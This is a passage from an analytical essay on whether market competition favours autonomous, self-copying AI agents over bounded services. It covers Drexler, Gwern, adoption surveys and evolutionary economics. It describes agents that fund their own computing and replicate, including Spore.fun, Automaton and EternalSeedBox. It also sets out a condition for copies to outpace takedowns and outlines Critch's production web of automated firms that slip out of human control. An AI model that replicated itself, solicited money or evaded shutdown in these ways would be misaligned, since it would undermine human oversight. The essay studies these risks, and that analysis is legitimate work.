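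Gwern's claim that agents learn better is a weaker objection to bounded services, because many of his examples are choices within a task. A translation model can focus on the most relevant words of a sentence, which he counts as a kind of action, but its task still ends with the translation. He also argues that an agent should do at least as well as a tool because it can always decline to act, though he acknowledges that this assumes the agent can learn when acting does not help. The power to act also has a drawback for buyers, since a service with a payment card could overspend.

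Peter McCluskey, who also discussed Drexler's report in 2019, was less sure that buyers would insist on agents. Drexler wanted people to break a project such as curing cancer into narrower goals and check each one. McCluskey guessed that the checks might delay a cure by hours or by months, and he expected most people to accept the delay to reduce the risk. He could not think of a realistic case where the delay would give someone a strong reason to use an agent instead, though he thought the cancer example came uncomfortably close. High-frequency trading seems to be such a case. McCluskey worried more about poorly funded start-ups than about large companies, and suggested that if developers had to adopt broad goals to compete, that would be a sign the services model was failing.

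Gwern acknowledges that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". This claim is weaker than his title suggests, and it allows for a design that gives up little speed.

### Keeping people in the decision

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler proposes such a design, which he calls a structured agency architecture. It separates planning, choice, action and assessment, and leaves the choice to people. He compares it to large organisations, where planning teams draft options, leaders choose among them, and operational units carry out the choice.

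For the language app, one service would draft three possible campaigns with their likely costs. A second would help the manager compare them, and the manager would pick one. A third would send the emails, with access to 400 addresses, a $2,000 discount budget and a Friday deadline. A fourth would measure the results, including revenue, so the manager would see the $480 loss before approving another discount. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler claims only that this design reduces the risk and accepts that it leaves some kinds of failure unaddressed.

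The main difference from the renewals agent is that in Drexler's design the manager holds the long-term goal, and each service receives a task that ends. The services may still share notes. McCluskey pointed out that memory complicates the question of whether a program's goal is narrow. For example, one call may record "discounts work" as a result, and a later call may treat it as a policy.

The cost of the separation depends mostly on how many decisions go to a person. If the manager's time costs $60 an hour and choosing a campaign takes half an hour a month, the separation costs $30 a month, far less than the $480 it could save. If the manager spends 2 minutes approving each of the 400 emails, the approvals take more than 13 hours and cost $800.

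Delay works the same way. Waiting a day for approval hardly affects a monthly campaign. But an agent that adjusts its offers every hour would make one change a day instead of 24 if it had to wait that long, and a competitor without the wait could react to a price cut the same afternoon. So competition gives firms a strong reason to take people out of small, frequent decisions but little reason to take them out of large, rare ones. The small decisions can still add up to a large one. If an agent gives one customer after another a discount, the company may end up cutting its price without anybody having decided to.

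Restrictions on one system can also shift work to another. In August 2026, OpenAI confined work with its Astra model to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training work fell by 59.2% over the following week, and that increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. The researchers were complying with the restriction and still found other uses for the computing. In a market, some of the work might go to a competitor.

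Another way to save time is to have software do the approving. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a Codex feature called Auto-review, which passes some final approvals to a separate reviewer agent. This keeps action separate from approval with little loss of speed. But a person no longer makes those choices, which Drexler's design reserves for people.

### How far the market has moved

Large companies have taken up agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Of the respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

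The survey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. That includes an agent that handles one insurance claim and stops, so the 40% figure does not show how many companies run agents with open-ended goals. Use is also lower within any one part of a business. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of the survey's respondents were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

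Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings to AI, about the same as the year before, although the share of large organisations scaling agents had grown by almost half. The question covered AI of every kind, so it does not measure what agents earn. But if agents already gave firms the advantage that Gwern expects, some of it should probably have appeared in this figure, unless competition had forced firms to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices. About one respondent in five also said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

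In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, about 6% of respondents reported large gains from AI. Their organisations were 2.7 times as likely as others to be scaling agents other than coding agents, which supports Gwern's argument. They were also more likely to have worked out when a person needs to check a model's output, which supports Drexler's. Better management could explain both differences, and the figures are self-reported.

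Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports that about half of the tool calls made through Anthropic's public API were for software engineering, while customer service, sales and finance accounted for a few per cent each. The renewals agent would belong to one of these small groups.

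In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the longest stretches of work without a person, about one in every thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The typical stretch was still around 45 seconds. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people gave it more freedom as they gained experience. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The company sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, autonomy could rise quickly without better models. The figures date from February 2026 and may already understate how long agents work alone.

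OpenAI's own researchers rely on agents more than most customers do. By mid-August 2026, their agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday, counting 8 hours as a day, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Yet over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention, though a substantial minority involved none. These proportions are approximate because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the sessions and left out those with unclear outcomes.

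High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents produced. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing and agents taking on bounded pieces of it. This looks a lot like Drexler's separation, and no law required it. But Drexler wants people to choose because the choice should be theirs, whereas OpenAI's researchers may be intervening largely because the agents still get stuck. If so, they will intervene less as the agents improve. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. It would take over part of the planning that people now do, although OpenAI says it would still work under human supervision.

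### Long runs, goals and copying

An agent can work alone for months without its own goals or control over its copying. A translation service might work through a national archive for weeks with no aim beyond the next page. The floppy-disk viruses of the 1990s copied themselves without planning anything. Figures for how long agents work alone don't measure whether they have their own goals or control their copying.

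The renewals agent runs for months, but its goal is a line of text that the manager can edit. It might form aims that nobody wrote down, such as getting a larger discount budget, because that would help it raise renewals. If the manager changes "renewals" to "revenue", the agent should drop those aims. A goal that belonged to the model would survive the edit. For instance, the model might keep steering customers towards discounts after the new instruction had made them pointless. Whether models have such goals is a question about their training, and we can't answer it by running an agent for a long time.

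Some agents have limited control over copying. The wrapper in *Agents' Last Exam* includes tools for starting and stopping sub-agents, and OpenAI's researchers use agents that launch others. The renewals agent might start ten sub-agents to write to ten groups of customers. These sub-agents would use its budget and end with the task, so they would not affect the number of agents running next year. People can also copy an agent together with what it has learned. Vaughan (2026) explains in *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail to the Code* that Codex saves each conversation as a thread, which users can later resume or split into two.

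The renewals agent could spread through people's decisions alone. If the managers see that renewals rose from 60% to 70%, they may install the same wrapper for the company's other apps, and a consultant may sell it to other firms. Unless somebody checks revenue, the version that gives money away will look better, and people will copy it more.

Each of those copies still needs a company to approve it and pay for it, and a company that notices the lost revenue can switch it off. In R4, the reply relies on this check to limit the number of copies. An agent that earned its own money and could rent its own computers would no longer need a company's approval.

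## What happens when an AI agent pays for its own computing and makes copies?

Before his 2019 report on bounded AI services, Drexler helped design a market for programs that would pay for their own computing. *Comparative Ecology*, his 1988 paper with Miller, calls this a direct market because the programs themselves would receive the earnings. In an indirect market, the earnings go to people and firms.

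Suppose a bakery chain finds that it makes more money by halving its prices an hour before closing. The chain keeps the extra profit, and nothing protects the method if the next manager drops it. Miller and Drexler wrote that such a pattern "is unable to rent more brain space", however much money it brings in. In a direct market, the method would be a program with its own account. It could charge each bakery a fee, use the fees to buy processor time, and run more copies of itself with small variations.

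Miller and Drexler proposed direct markets to make software improve faster. In human markets, the profits from a new practice don't reliably go to whatever produced it. In their design, a program that created other programs would negotiate a share of what those programs later earned.

A baker can give up a bad pricing method and stay in business. Human culture therefore evolves through selection among ideas, not among people, which is why Miller and Drexler regarded "social darwinism" as a confusion. In a direct market, however, a bad method disappears when the program using it goes broke. They acknowledged that this makes evolution there "more like 'social darwinism'" than like the evolution of human societies. They also observed that going broke does not hurt programs, because programs are not people.

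The reply to the Malthusian worry depends on people deciding how many copies to run, as they do in R4. In a direct market, the program makes that decision and pays with its own money, and a company that rents out computers has little reason to turn away a paying customer.

### The accounts of a self-copying agent

Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for online shops. It earns $12 a day and spends $10: $5 on model calls, $1 on other software services, $2 on a server, 50 cents on transaction fees and $1.50 on attempts that fail. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a position paper from Singapore and Berkeley, use the same five costs to define an agent that can fund itself:

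E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

The left side is expected revenue over some period, and the right side lists the costs in the order above. The example agent's revenue exceeds its costs by $2 a day. If a copy costs $60 to set up, the agent can afford one every 30 days. If each copy does as well as its parent, one agent becomes two after 30 days, four after 60 and 512 after 270.

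Now suppose shops will pay no more than $10,000 a day in total for product descriptions. Up to 833 agents can earn $12 each. With 900 agents, each earns $11.11 and needs 54 days to save for a copy. With 990, each earns $10.10 and needs 594 days. At 1,000 agents, each earns the $10 it costs to run, so copying stops and the whole $10,000 goes to the companies that sell the agents computing and other services. This is the Malthusian dynamic again, but no owner has to decide to reinvest the surplus.

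The model that these agents call can remain a bounded service while they multiply. When an agent makes a copy, it starts another wrapper with its own wallet, and both wrappers send prompts to the same model, which the model company runs for all its customers. Only the wrapper's code and instructions multiply. R3 is still true of the model, and the wrapper doesn't need a drive either, because a line of code that starts a copy whenever savings reach $60 is enough.

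### What people have built

Some programmers have tried to make software of this kind on purpose. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program that could copy itself, which ran in 2022 on a test version of Ethereum, a shared ledger that can also run programs. The project's stated aim was to make artificial agents that live for themselves, "not as a tool for humans".

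Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the computing network Phala launched in December 2024, used real money and language models. Automaton followed in 2026, from Conway Research, a project of the Canadian engineer Sigil Wen. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, September 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a fleet of file-sharing servers that has so far run only in simulation. Qu and colleagues set out how an agent might work but did not build one.

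| | Spore.fun | Automaton | Self-sovereign agent | EternalSeedBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent controls | A wallet, its own cryptocurrency token and an account on X | A wallet and rented servers | A wallet, which it may share with its developer | A Bitcoin wallet and one rented server |
| Who supplies the model | Runs on Phala's computers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others | Companies that sell access to models | Nobody, since it follows fixed rules |
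| What triggers copying | A token valuation of $500,000 | "Success", without a stated figure | Savings above a set budget | Enough money for a child plus about three months' rent |
| What varies | Posting habits, prompts and trading settings | The child's instructions, and each agent's edits to its own code | Strategy, tools and code | How much money a server keeps in reserve |
| Result | 13 descendants, none alive in May 2025 | The maker claims earnings | None, as it is a proposal | 268 births in a simulation with generous income |

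### Where the money comes from

The best independent record of such agents is of the Spore.fun project. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for about four months, using blockchain records, 17,214 posts by the original agent and interviews with two of the developers. Each new agent issued a meme coin, a token whose price depends almost entirely on attention, and used the proceeds to pay for its computing. An agent was supposed to delete itself if its token did not reach a target within a set time, for example 14 days.

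The copying worked as the designers intended. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and the next three generations had six, four and one. But by 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Fast traders had repeatedly bought the first tokens of new agents, which left those agents short of money. Patches to the launch procedure made this harder, though one also annoyed ordinary buyers.

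The $500,000 trigger was based on the token's valuation, not on earnings. If a token has a billion units and the last buyer paid $0.0005 for one, its valuation is $500,000, even if traders have spent a total of only a few thousand dollars on it. Spore.fun therefore selected agents for their ability to attract speculators, and an agent could have offspring without ever doing a job that a customer wanted.

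According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), the people who hold a parent's tokens vote on the characteristics and purpose of its children, although Phala claims that its agents evolve without human intervention. These voters act much like dog breeders, and the developers also had some control through the patches. The experiment produced only 13 descendants, so it provides little evidence about what such agents would become over hundreds of generations. It does show that a program can trigger its own copying and pay for its own computing with money it controls.

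The claims for Automaton are bolder and less well supported. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's public description, calls it the first AI that can "earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve". When an agent's credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when the credit runs out. *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, reported that, according to the launch site, the first agent was already earning money. But the project's description gives no figures for earnings or offspring. It also includes a command that lets the creator add money to an agent, so an agent that is still running may not have earned enough to support itself.

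Data from the wider market suggest that few such agents have many customers. Automatons register themselves under the ERC-8004 standard. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* classed 32,865 of 34,019 registered agents as inactive, and only 35 had more than four recorded clients. Many entries came from bulk registrations, so some may never have been working agents. Hoang (2026), in *AI Agents Were Supposed to Power a New Economy on Blockchain*, reported that transactions on x402, a payment standard that Automaton uses, had fallen by more than 90%. Neither source covers Automaton separately.

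Another project, build or die, publishes *The Graveyard*, a list of 66 of its agents that stopped, many because their deposit ran out and some because a user shut them down. An agent called gpthustle lasted 653 cycles, and its last message expressed regret about an email list it had only just begun to collect. Another agent spent its 60 cycles writing the date to a file and reading it back. The list leaves out agents that are still running, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

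Qu and colleagues are more hopeful about earnings. They cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a different system that costs about $1 an hour to run, according to its makers. Running an agent nonstop at that price would cost $168 a week, so an income of $200 would leave $32 for everything else, though the report covers only one week. Qu and colleagues also point to tests in which agents produced enough value on some tasks to cover their costs. Most such tests give agents one isolated task at a time, whereas a freelancer also has to find the next job.

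Some agents ask for donations instead. According to *I'm not trying to convince you of anything* in Tom's Guide, an AI agent emailed the Oxford researcher Toby Ord to ask for money to keep running. Hu and Rong describe a more successful appeal by an AI account called Terminal of Truths, which obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen.

Miller and Drexler did not expect a strategy of living on gifts from other programs to last, because programs that gave money away would lose ground to programs that kept it. People, however, do not compete with agents for processor time in the same way, and they can keep giving as long as they have wages. A direct market with human donors could therefore favour agents that inspire sympathy, much as the thumbs-up button favoured flattery in GPT-4o.

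### Selection for faster copying

O5 is the claim that surplus goes into expansion. In an indirect market, this claim needs separate support, because the owner of a profitable program can spend the surplus on something else. In a direct market, selection can provide that support.

Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the money. Each copy can keep everything it earns, all the copies can share a wallet with the developer, who can stop them by withdrawing the funds, or the developer can tax a fraction of each copy's surplus. Suppose one developer releases an untaxed agent that earns $12 a day and keeps its $2 surplus, and another releases a version that hands over half of that surplus. The taxed agent saves $1 a day, so it copies itself every 60 days instead of every 30. Starting from one of each, there are 256 untaxed agents and 16 taxed agents after 240 days.

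If the two versions serve the same market, most agents will be untaxed by the time earnings fall to $10 and copying stops. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets and taxes to come first, because developers profit from them. They also think some developers will release fully independent agents as experiments. On these figures, a few such experiments would be enough for agents that benefit only their suppliers and customers to outnumber those that earn money for their developers.

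EternalSeedBox is a more direct test of which variants spread. Each server shares openly licensed videos and decides every 12 hours whether to extend its lease or start a child. When it is nearly out of money, it sends what remains to the richest server it can find. Each server inherits a number, which Dogariu and Pouwelse call caution, that sets how many days of rent it must have left after paying for a child. Caution ranges from 81 to 114 days, and each child's differs slightly from its parent's.

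While income was coming in, the less cautious half of the servers produced a copy about every 34 days on average, against about 51 days for the more cautious half. Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected the more cautious servers to make up for this by surviving better when income stopped, but their death rate was slightly higher. They conclude that selection favoured low caution.

The birth rates support the conclusion better than the population does. At day 450, the most cautious of three groups made up 43% of the live servers and the least cautious 40%, so fast copying had not taken over. The simulation also favoured expansion. It set income at ten times the rent, although about half the payments never arrived, and it stopped paying only briefly, when the fleet outgrew the computer running the simulation. Servers that saved might well have done better in a market with a long slump.

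In a separate run, servers copied themselves but earned no income. The first server began with €10,000 and had 33 descendants within 25 simulated days. The last one expired on day 153. With rent at €3.27 a day, a single server that never copied itself could have kept running for more than eight years on the same money.

Real customers might not pay enough either. The fleet's storage costs about €241 per terabyte a month, roughly ten times the commercial price. Dogariu and Pouwelse think the fleet could attract people whose material companies refuse to host, but they leave the payment system for later work.

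### Suppliers that can say no

A self-funding agent still buys everything it needs from suppliers. In the example, a $2-a-day increase in the price of model calls would end all copying, even with plenty of customers left. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, cites the argument that an agent's autonomy depends on infrastructure as well as on the model. An automaton can switch between models, which puts it in a better position than an agent that depends on a single company, but its servers and its access to models both come through Conway's own cloud.

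EternalSeedBox rents every server through one marketplace, so a price rise there would slow copying across the whole fleet. The person who controls the project's code is in practice the fleet's owner, because each server checks that code every minute and installs any change. That person could lower the threshold for copying or remove the copying rule with a single edit. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to replace this arrangement with a vote among the people who use the network.

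Payments are another obstacle. Banks want to know who their customers are, so all of these projects use cryptocurrency, which anyone or anything with the right key can spend. Qu and colleagues point out that some sellers of computing and model access already accept it. But many of the websites where an agent might find work check identities or ban automated accounts.

Copies can outlast such obstacles if they appear faster than suppliers and websites remove them. Qu and colleagues write the condition as

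λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where the first rate counts new working copies and the second counts copies that others shut down. In the example, every agent that survives a 30-day round can pay for one copy, so the number of survivors doubles. The population therefore grows if more than half of the agents survive each round. If bans and closed accounts remove 60% of them, 1,000 agents become 800 after one round and 640 after two.

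Qu and colleagues reply to sceptics that centralized control "affects prevalence, not existence". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks companies and governments can prevent every self-funding agent, and Qu and colleagues add that even a few could do serious harm. But the Malthusian worry depends on prevalence, because it would take a great many copies to use up an economy's wealth. If controls keep self-funding agents rare, R5 could still hold for the economy as a whole.

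### Who owns the wallet?

An agent can control money without legally owning it. Qu and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that legal systems do not recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, and usually hold the developer, deployer or operator liable for what it does. They cite a 2025 case in Florida in which a federal judge let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developers over a teenager's suicide.

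An agent without legal standing can't sue a host that takes its payment and closes its account. Software can enforce Miller and Drexler's rule against theft inside a closed system, but an agent that rents computers from a company has no such protection. The direct markets people have built so far therefore stay direct only while the suppliers cooperate.

It may also be hard to find the person who is liable. After several generations of copies that rewrite their own instructions, the agent that causes harm may have little in common with the original, and the person who launched the original may have lost interest or disappeared. Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal status, somewhat like a company's, so that a court could fine them or require them to carry insurance. They warn that full personhood could let developers shift the blame to an agent that has no money. They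 would prefer that courts could freeze an agent's funds while the people who enable or profit from it remain liable.

Rules of this kind would also make it harder for an agent to pay for copies. If each new agent had to post a $600 bond before it could trade, the agent that earns $12 a day would need 330 days to save for a copy instead of 30. Compulsory insurance at $2 a day would use up its entire surplus. An agent that ignored the rules would avoid both costs and copy faster than one that obeyed, so the rules' effect would depend on whether hosts and model companies checked for the bond before accepting an agent's money.

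## How strongly does competition select among AI products and firms?

Few AI agents control their own money, and most AI services still earn money for companies. The objection therefore depends heavily on O3, the claim that competition is strong enough and lasts long enough for differences between competitors to add up. Economists have debated a similar claim about ordinary firms since 1950, and some have measured how strongly markets select among those firms.

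### Profit without the right motive

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that when the future is uncertain, no firm can follow profit maximisation as a rule, although textbook economics assumes that firms do. A manager choosing between a safe product and a risky one can compare the ranges of possible results, but the ranges overlap, so the manager can't know which product will earn more.

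Alchian suggested looking at what the market does to firms instead of what firms intend. A firm survives if it makes profits and disappears if it makes losses, whatever its owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads. Only one road has petrol stations, so after a while all the cars still moving are on that road. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, the traffic pattern changes, although no driver has changed course.

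He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a researcher that it has not changed its workforce. Firms that already used more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs than their rivals, so they are more likely to survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. Similarly, if the price of automated customer service halves, the call centres that already relied on it gain an advantage, and the industry can become more automated even if no manager decides to automate.

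This kind of selection doesn't require firms to do as well as they could. Alchian compared it to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if they all loaf. An AI company can therefore spend some of its income on safety research and survive, as long as it makes a profit against its actual competitors.

Survivors may also be lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. About a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players leave the game to their heirs. The chance that a pair is still playing after n tosses is roughly 0.8/√n, so a game a hundred times as long leaves a tenth as many pairs. A company that has lasted a century may likewise have no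 special merit, and we can't tell whether it does without knowing how many companies started out with it.

### What firms inherit

Luck doesn't accumulate, so lasting change requires something like heredity. In Alchian's account, imitation plays that role. Firms copy what successful firms seem to have in common, such as a standard markup or advertising budget, and sometimes innovate by copying imperfectly.

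In their 1982 book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines to genes. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as how a bank decides who gets a loan. In *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics*, Nelson and Winter (2002) describe firms' behaviour as governed by skills and routines that learning and selection shape. In their models, profitable firms expand, and unprofitable ones shrink or look for better methods. A routine becomes more common when the firm that uses it grows, so it can spread without the firm having offspring.

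Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, treat routines as the replicators and the firm as what carries them through competition, much like Dawkins's vehicles. They also explain why copies of habits are imperfect. People can't copy the state of a colleague's brain, so they imitate what the colleague does and eventually form a habit of their own. If an experienced loan officer has started skipping a page of the form, a trainee may learn the shorter version without knowing about the missing page.

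The theory may not need routines at all. *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?* (2006), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, argues that it is enough for firms to adjust slowly. If fuel prices double and delivery companies take five years to replace their vans, the companies that happen to own electric vans will gain market share in the meantime. This makes O3 easier to satisfy for short episodes of selection, but it doesn't explain how advantages would build on one another over many rounds.

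The economist Milton Friedman went further than Alchian, arguing that economists could safely assume that firms maximise profits because selection would eliminate those that didn't. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls testing this argument in his doctoral dissertation with simple models of an evolving industry. The result depended on several assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned.

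Profit leads to selection among firms only if profitable firms grow or others copy them. Suppose the most profitable bakery in a town belongs to a family that spends the profits on holidays instead of expanding. The other bakeries lose no customers to it, and if none of them copies its methods, those methods stay in one shop.

### Why firms copy badly

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern notes that some firms are much more efficient than others for long periods, yet the best ones don't clone themselves and take over one industry after another. Companies vary, and markets select among them, but he thinks they lack replication. If firms copied themselves as well as bacteria do, most of today's companies might be descendants of the best company of fifty years ago. A large company can set up a new one, but the new company has different people and may have none of what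 made the parent successful.

Bankruptcy also reveals little about why a company failed. The company made millions of decisions, and the fault could lie with its accountant, its location or a new regulation. Gwern points out that evolution across many companies can still sort good decisions from bad ones, but it is slow and expensive, and it works only if the survivors' methods are copied reliably.

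In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that companies pass on their traits too inaccurately for the effects of selection to build up. DNA passes to the next generation with about one error per hundred million bases, so small advantages can accumulate over millions of generations. A company's character depends heavily on its leaders, who can't be copied. If each spin-off keeps half of what made its parent distinctive, only a sixteenth remains after four generations, and most of the effect of earlier selection is lost.

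Yudkowsky also describes a gene with a 3% advantage, which takes 768 generations to spread. If companies had a new generation every ten years, this would take more than 7,000 years. He concludes that human intelligence explains nearly all the complex features of companies, and that selection through bankruptcy adds only a little.

A reader of his post qualified the argument by noting that selection may need thousands of generations to build something complicated, but only one step to pick out a dangerous variant that already exists. The reader's example was a population of tiny self-copying machines in which one loses the part that makes it stop copying. The same could be true of an AI agent that keeps all its earnings for copying itself, since a developer can write that rule in an afternoon.

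Another reader pointed out that companies copy one another's successful ideas without reproducing. They often do, but imitation can be slow. A third reader replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, although its advocates had been promoting it since the 1930s.

Imitation can spread a routine without enlarging the firm that invented it, as it can with software features. If one airline finds a faster way to board passengers and its rivals copy it within a year, the first airline gains little. So even when selection among routines is strong, the same firms can stay in business.

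### The record of ordinary firms

In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009, counting a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales. About half the companies in a typical group had died after ten years, although estimates of the time this took ranged from 7 to 12 years depending on the method.

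Most of the companies that disappeared had not failed in the ordinary sense. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the disappearances, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. If these proportions hold at every age, only about 4% of companies go bankrupt or into liquidation in their first ten years on the market. The true failure rate is probably higher, because some companies sell themselves when they are in trouble and 28% of the disappearances had other causes. But an acquired company often keeps operating inside the buyer, and may keep its routines.

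A company's chance of disappearing in a given year was roughly the same at every age. If selection were steadily removing weak companies, we would expect that chance to fall with age. Suppose half of all companies have a 5% chance of disappearing each year and the other half have a 15% chance. The combined rate starts at 10% and falls to 6% after 20 years, because by then about 90% of the survivors are from the safer half.

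The data showed no large fall of this sort. Perhaps companies that reach the stock market don't differ much in ways that last, or their rivals improve as fast as they do. However, companies that were larger when they entered the data lasted longer, and Daepp and colleagues suspect that more companies survive for a very long time than a constant death rate would predict.

In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied what helps a producer survive, using industries in which they could observe prices and quantities separately. Most earlier research had measured productivity by revenue, which mixes up how much a producer produces with how much customers will pay for it.

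Suppose two concrete plants use the same labour and materials. One makes 110 truckloads and sells them at $900 each, for $99,000. The other makes 100 and sells them at $1,000 each, for $100,000. Measured by revenue, the second plant looks slightly more productive, although the first makes 10% more concrete. Foster and colleagues found that more efficient producers tend to charge less, so revenue figures had understated how much efficiency and demand each affect survival.

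Markets therefore select for profitability, and a less efficient producer can survive if enough customers prefer it. An AI company may likewise survive with a chatbot that is worse at its job but better at pleasing people. In an earlier version of the paper, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005) add that young producers charge lower prices than established ones, which hides part of the young producers' efficiency advantage. For the same reason, AI start-ups that charge low prices to attract users could look weaker than they are.

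The economist Giovanni Dosi and his colleagues have compared selection between firms with learning inside them. Average productivity in an industry can rise because firms improve or because better firms gain market share. If s_i is a firm's share, p_i its productivity and P the industry average, then for small changes

ΔP = Σ s_i Δp_i + Σ (p_i − P) Δs_i.

The first sum measures learning and the second measures selection, much like the two terms of the Price equation. For example, two firms with productivities of 100 and 120 might each have half the market. If both improve by 5 points and the more productive firm's share rises to 52%, average productivity rises from 110 to 115.4. Learning accounts for 5 points of that increase and selection for 0.4.

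Dosi and his colleagues found that learning contributed much more than selection to productivity growth in manufacturing data from France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Differences in productivity also explained only a small part of why some firms grew faster than others.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that markets quickly replace bad firms with good ones, at least in the industries covered. It is weaker evidence about what happens to routines, because learning includes copying competitors. If every firm in an industry adopts a profitable but harmful practice, market shares may hardly change, and all the change will count as learning. Nelson stresses that economic evolution differs from biological evolution because people often innovate and select on purpose, with fairly good knowledge.

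### Firms that could copy themselves

These findings concern firms made up of people, and AI might change that. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies in which AIs do all the work, including management. He is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms would operate.

Patel argues that an automated firm could copy its best workers with their skills and experience intact. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together and assign them to a thousand projects. Copies of the chief executive could replace the middle managers, and a central model could absorb what all of them learned. Patel cites Gwern's puzzle about why the best corporations don't take over, and concludes that automated firms would not be held back in the same way, because their culture and knowledge would be in files.

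If a spin-off keeps 99% of what made its parent distinctive instead of half, about 96% remains after four generations and 37% after a hundred, so advantages would have time to add up. Generations could also be shorter, since starting a copy might take hours, while building a company takes years.

But selection also requires variation, as Yudkowsky points out in discussing machines that copy themselves perfectly. Suppose all 50 insurers in a country rent the same claims agent from the same AI company. Each has copied the routine exactly, so claims handling can no longer make one insurer more profitable than another. Competition would have to act on whatever still differs, such as customer data or advertising.

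Exact copying would also make imitation easier, because a rival could get a company's whole team by stealing a file, rather than one person by hiring its best engineer. For this reason, Patel expects intellectual property and data to become a firm's main protection. A firm with a good routine will grow if that protection holds. If it fails, the routine will spread to every firm, and the one that developed it may gain no more than an airline whose rivals copy its quicker boarding method.

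Selection between firms could even weaken if the firms became very large. Companies exist partly because organizing work internally can cost less than buying it on the market, and Patel expects AI to lower the internal costs a great deal. An automated company might then copy a supplier's abilities instead of paying the supplier. Selection has far fewer firms to act on in an industry of three than in an industry of 10,000, where a few hundred can fail each year and leave thousands competing. A large firm could still run an internal competition by giving more computing to departments that perform well, but its managers would set the rules.

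Patel doubts that one firm would take over the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans can drift from what customers want. Profit and loss would remain as an outside check. He acknowledges in a footnote that the owners could have trouble supervising such a firm, since its AI managers would know everything about it and the shareholders roughly nothing. This matters for R4, which relies on people to decide when another copy is not worth its cost.

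### The production web

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario he called the production web, in which competition among automated firms could go badly wrong even if no AI set out to cause harm.

The scenario begins when some companies adopt software that does a manager's work. They make decisions faster than their rivals, so others follow, and those that keep more people in charge lose business. In time, automated mining companies sell metal to automated factories, which sell machines back to the mines. Each company pursues its own production or profit targets. Together, the companies become so complex that people can't easily tell whether their activity benefits humans, and so important to daily life that nobody can simply shut them down. Eventually the companies damage or use up things that people need and machines don't, such as clean water and farmland.

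Critch mainly argues that removing one participant would not change the outcome. If a factory decided to slow down, another would take its orders. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process because it would continue no matter which agents carried it out. Similarly, when OpenAI restricted its Astra model, its researchers turned to other models.

The scenario seriously challenges the reply because it doesn't depend on O4. None of the AI services has to resist withdrawal or seek control over its copying. They can all stay within their bounds while the firm that combines them becomes less and less responsive to people.

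Another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, questioned whether this could happen if each firm's AI served its owners. The owners don't want to run out of clean water, so an AI that understood their interests would warn them about the danger and could help them negotiate limits with other firms. On this view, the production web requires AIs that fail to do what their owners want, so fixing that failure would do much to prevent it.

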